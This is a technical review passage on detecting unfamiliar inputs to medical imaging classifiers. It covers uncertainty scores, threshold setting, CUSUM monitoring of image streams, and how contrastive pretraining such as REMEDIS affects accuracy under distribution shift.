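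A hospital can label a sample of images from a new scanner and measure how often the classifier is wrong, but it cannot do this for a disease it has no images of. A score chosen because it detects familiar errors may not detect that disease.

Li and colleagues show how the two tasks can conflict. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier can reasonably be uncertain about which label to give. Scores based on uncertainty separated these familiar photographs from photographs of new objects with an AUROC of only about 60%. Similarly, a medical classifier might be as uncertain about an image showing two familiar conditions as about one showing an unseen disease.

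### Using two scores

One response is to compute a separate score for each question. van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, did this for a network that outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum on MRI scans before radiotherapy. They ran the network 50 times on each scan, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and averaged the predictions. The entropy of the average measures the total uncertainty about each pixel. Mutual information measures how much the runs disagree:

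$$\text{MI}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

where $p_t$ holds the class probabilities from run $t$, $\bar p$ is their average over $T$ runs, and $H$ is entropy. Suppose two runs both give a pixel a 50% chance of being prostate. The entropy of the average is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero, because the runs agree that the pixel is ambiguous. If one run says 90% and the other 10%, the entropy of the average is again 0.69, but the mutual information is 0.37.

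van Lente and colleagues used entropy to mark pixels that a clinician should check, and the average mutual information to flag whole scans. The unfamiliar scans came from ten healthy volunteers and used an MRI sequence with a different contrast. Mutual information separated them perfectly from the patients' scans. The flag would also have been useful, because the network's outlines were much worse on these scans. The Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline, fell from 85.7% to 64.6% for the prostate.

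The study was small and retrospective, with ten patients in the familiar test set and only one kind of unfamiliar scan. Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that mutual information would work as well with more training data. It reflects uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar images still exist. In their experiment with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made OOD detection based on this uncertainty worse.

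### Setting a threshold without unfamiliar images

A hospital usually has no representative set of OOD images, so it has to set the threshold from familiar ones. The simplest way is to score familiar images that the developer kept out of training and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, which should flag about 5% of such images. With 1,000 independent images, the true rate is likely between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The rate is less certain if the images come from only a few patients. This method controls false flags but doesn't measure how many OOD images the detector will catch.

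Another common rule flags any score more than three standard deviations from the average. If the scores were normally distributed, it would flag only 0.27% of familiar images. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) used this rule on CT slices in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, and their best detector flagged 11.6% of the familiar test slices. One possible cause is that they calculated the limits from the encoder's training images, which can score as more typical than new images of the same kind. Another is that the scores were not normally distributed.

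A threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another. Suppose scores for familiar images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of them. If images from a new hospital score 1 higher on average, the same threshold flags 26% of them, even if the classifier is just as accurate on them. If they score 1 lower, it flags only 0.4%, and unseen diseases at that hospital may also be more likely to go unflagged.

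The new hospital could restore the 5% rate by resetting the threshold using its own images. But this defines its images as normal, including any the classifier reads badly. The hospital should therefore check the classifier's accuracy on a labelled local sample before changing the threshold.

The same problem affects thresholds based on errors. Jaeger and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose a threshold so that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than 15% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The limit held on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images but began to fail when they added corruptions such as blur. The guarantee depends on future images coming from the same population as the validation images, and at a new site they may not.

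### A contrastive detector for CT slices

Zamzmi and colleagues tested whether a detector could accept axial CT slices, which cut across the body, and flag coronal and sagittal slices, which run lengthwise. A model trained on axial slices may perform poorly on the other two. The images came from a MedMNIST collection and measured only 28 × 28 pixels. The detector compared each slice's encoder features with the average features of axial slices. The table gives the results in percent. Sensitivity is the share of non-axial slices flagged, and specificity is the share of axial slices accepted.

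| ResNet-18 training | Score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Cosine | 98.5 | 88.4 |
| Cross-entropy | Cosine | 98.0 | 83.0 |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis | 96.6 | 84.9 |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 97.7 | 84.9 |

The contrastive network with a cosine score did best, but the differences are small. Its advantage in specificity is uncertain because the paper's text gives its specificity as 84.8% instead of 88.4%. The text also swaps the two networks' sensitivities.

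All the encoders were trained with labels that distinguished axial from non-axial slices, so they had already learned the difference that the detector was supposed to find. The result shows that a detector can recognise a known kind of wrong input, but it is weak evidence of how a detector would handle inputs that nobody anticipated.

The chest X-ray tests are closer to that situation, because the encoders learned only to separate healthy from abnormal X-rays. Ordinary training did better here. With the cosine score, it flagged 98.4% of images that were not chest X-rays and accepted 99.1% of familiar ones, compared with 93.2% and 94.8% for contrastive training. The detector did worse on harder shifts, flagging 85.4% of children's chest X-rays while wrongly flagging 14.9% of familiar images. For adult X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the figures were 85.2% and 17.4%.

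### Watching a stream of images

A detector that is too unreliable to use on a single image may still detect a change in a hospital's images, because averaging a day's scores cancels much of their noise. Pooling the crops from a histology slide has the same effect.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over several days. For an increase in the daily average $x_i$, it calculates

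$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-k)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the normal average and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. A second sum tracks decreases. The chart raises an alarm when either sum passes a limit $h$. Zamzmi and colleagues describe half a standard deviation as a common choice for $k$ and four standard deviations for $h$.

If the daily average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, CUSUM gains half a standard deviation on a typical day and passes its limit in about nine days. A rule that raises an alarm only when a single day exceeds three standard deviations has a 2.3% chance of doing so each day, so it takes 44 days on average. But CUSUM also raises more false alarms. With these settings, normally distributed scores and no change in the images, it raises one about every 168 days, compared with every 370 days for the three-standard-deviation rule.

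Zamzmi and colleagues simulated two months of monitoring with 100 CT slices a day. Up to 1% of slices were non-axial in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. CUSUM detected the change two days after it began. The three-standard-deviation rule raised an alarm on day 34, but the average was back within the limits on most later days. When the group added children's X-rays to a stream of adult ones, CUSUM detected the change within a day, but it had raised false alarms beforehand.

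A stream alarm calls for a different response from a flag on one image because it doesn't identify which patient's diagnosis to doubt. A single patient with an unseen disease will hardly change the daily average. A hospital that receives an alarm should look for a cause, such as a new protocol or a type of scan sent to the classifier by mistake, and measure the classifier's accuracy on recent cases. Zamzmi and colleagues stress that their method does not identify the cause, and they did not test what to do after an alarm.

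### Making the classifier more accurate instead

For many covariate shifts, a correct diagnosis is better than a flag. Li and colleagues argue that developers should decide which they want, because the goals can conflict. In their test, outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. Developers also design networks to give the same answer despite changes in appearance, so their answers are a poor way to detect those changes.

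Contrastive training can also be used to improve accuracy. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) developed a method called REMEDIS. It takes a network trained on labelled everyday photographs, trains it with SimCLR on unlabelled medical images, and then uses ordinary training on labelled medical images. They compared it with the same procedure without the SimCLR stage.

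The table gives results in percent before any retraining in the new setting. For skin conditions, the metric is top-3 accuracy, the share of cases where the right condition is among the model's first three choices. For the other tasks, it is AUROC for the medical prediction, not for OOD detection.

| Task | Original setting, without SimCLR | Original setting, REMEDIS | New setting, without SimCLR | New setting, REMEDIS |
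|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 92.3 | 92.6 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 89.1 | 90.2 | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 81.6 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Lymph node metastases | 91.6 | 95.4 | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| Colorectal cancer survival | 69.9 | 74.8 | 66.4 | 71.2 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 86.9 | 87.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 |

REMEDIS performed better in the new setting on all six tasks, by 0.8 to 8.5 points. But it clearly reduced the drop in performance from moving to a new setting only for metastases, from 12.5 to 7.8 points. The drop shrank from 15.8 to 14.5 points for mammograms and changed by about half a point or less on the other four tasks, so REMEDIS mostly improved performance by similar amounts in both settings.

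Factors other than an unfamiliar source also contributed to the drops. The metastasis model moved from breast cancer to colorectal cancer, and the skin model moved from general teledermatology to clinics that focus on skin cancer. The survival data, by contrast, came from later years at the same institution.

The SimCLR stage used 50 million unlabelled patches from 32 groups of cancer cases, which the comparison network was not trained on. Some of the improvement on metastases could therefore come from the variety of these images rather than from the contrastive loss. The saving in labels is perhaps the stronger result for hospitals. When Azizi and colleagues retrained the models with labels from the new setting, REMEDIS needed between 1% and 33% of those labels to match the comparison network. The journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning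 for diagnostic imaging* (2023), also presents REMEDIS as a remedy for lower performance outside the training setting.

Later studies have mixed results, and few test the same thing. *Rethinking Domain‐Specific Pretraining by Supervised or Self‐Supervised Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used REMEDIS and another chest X-ray model to choose which images experts should label first. In six of eight experiments, the medical models failed to beat similar networks trained on ImageNet. This is evidence that medical pretraining doesn't always give better features, but the study didn't measure accuracy at a new hospital.

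*How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* is closer to that question. It compared how well models graded diabetic retinopathy in photographs from an outside collection, without retraining their encoders. The AUROC fell by 7.0 points for MedSigLIP, which was trained contrastively on images and text, by 28.6 points for RETFound, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of retinal images, and by 23.6 points for EfficientNet-B0, a supervised network. The models also differ in training data, so the contrastive loss is only one possible reason for MedSigLIP's smaller drop.

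Features from large-scale pretraining can still depend heavily on the medical centre. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models for tissue slides. In nine of them, the similarity between images' features depended more on the medical centre than on the type of cancer. Such features may help detect a slide from a new centre, but they can also lead a classifier to rely on the centre instead of the tissue.

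Adding more hospitals to the training data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models of electrocardiograms* found that combining several groups of patients in contrastive pretraining improved performance on familiar groups but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. One plausible reason is that the network could tell many recordings apart by their source. The study's remedy, ID batch, reduced the loss of performance.

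### Evidence from clinical use

None of these studies measured what happened to patients when clinicians received OOD flags. Azizi and colleagues used retrospective data to simulate new clinical settings, and Zamzmi and colleagues simulated the monitoring period. Obaido and colleagues found that many studies of contrastive learning in medicine still emphasise results on familiar data and do little testing across several centres.

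Bernhardt and colleagues cite existing clinical triage systems that handle only the cases where their confidence is high and refer the rest to a person. These systems are precedents for letting a score change who makes the decision, but their scores measure confidence in the diagnosis rather than how unfamiliar the image is.

Most of the monitoring study's authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their paper is a proof of concept and does not set out what the FDA requires of manufacturers. The paper tests its framework only on a model's input images, though the framework could be adapted to monitor the model's outputs.

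How a system presents a flag may matter as much as how it calculates one. Bernhardt and colleagues point to evidence that wrong predictions can mislead even expert readers. If a screen shows "eczema" beside a warning that the image is unfamiliar, the clinician may still give the diagnosis too much weight. A prospective trial could compare this display with one that hides the system's diagnosis until the clinician has recorded their own. It could measure missed diseases, unnecessary reviews and the time each review takes.
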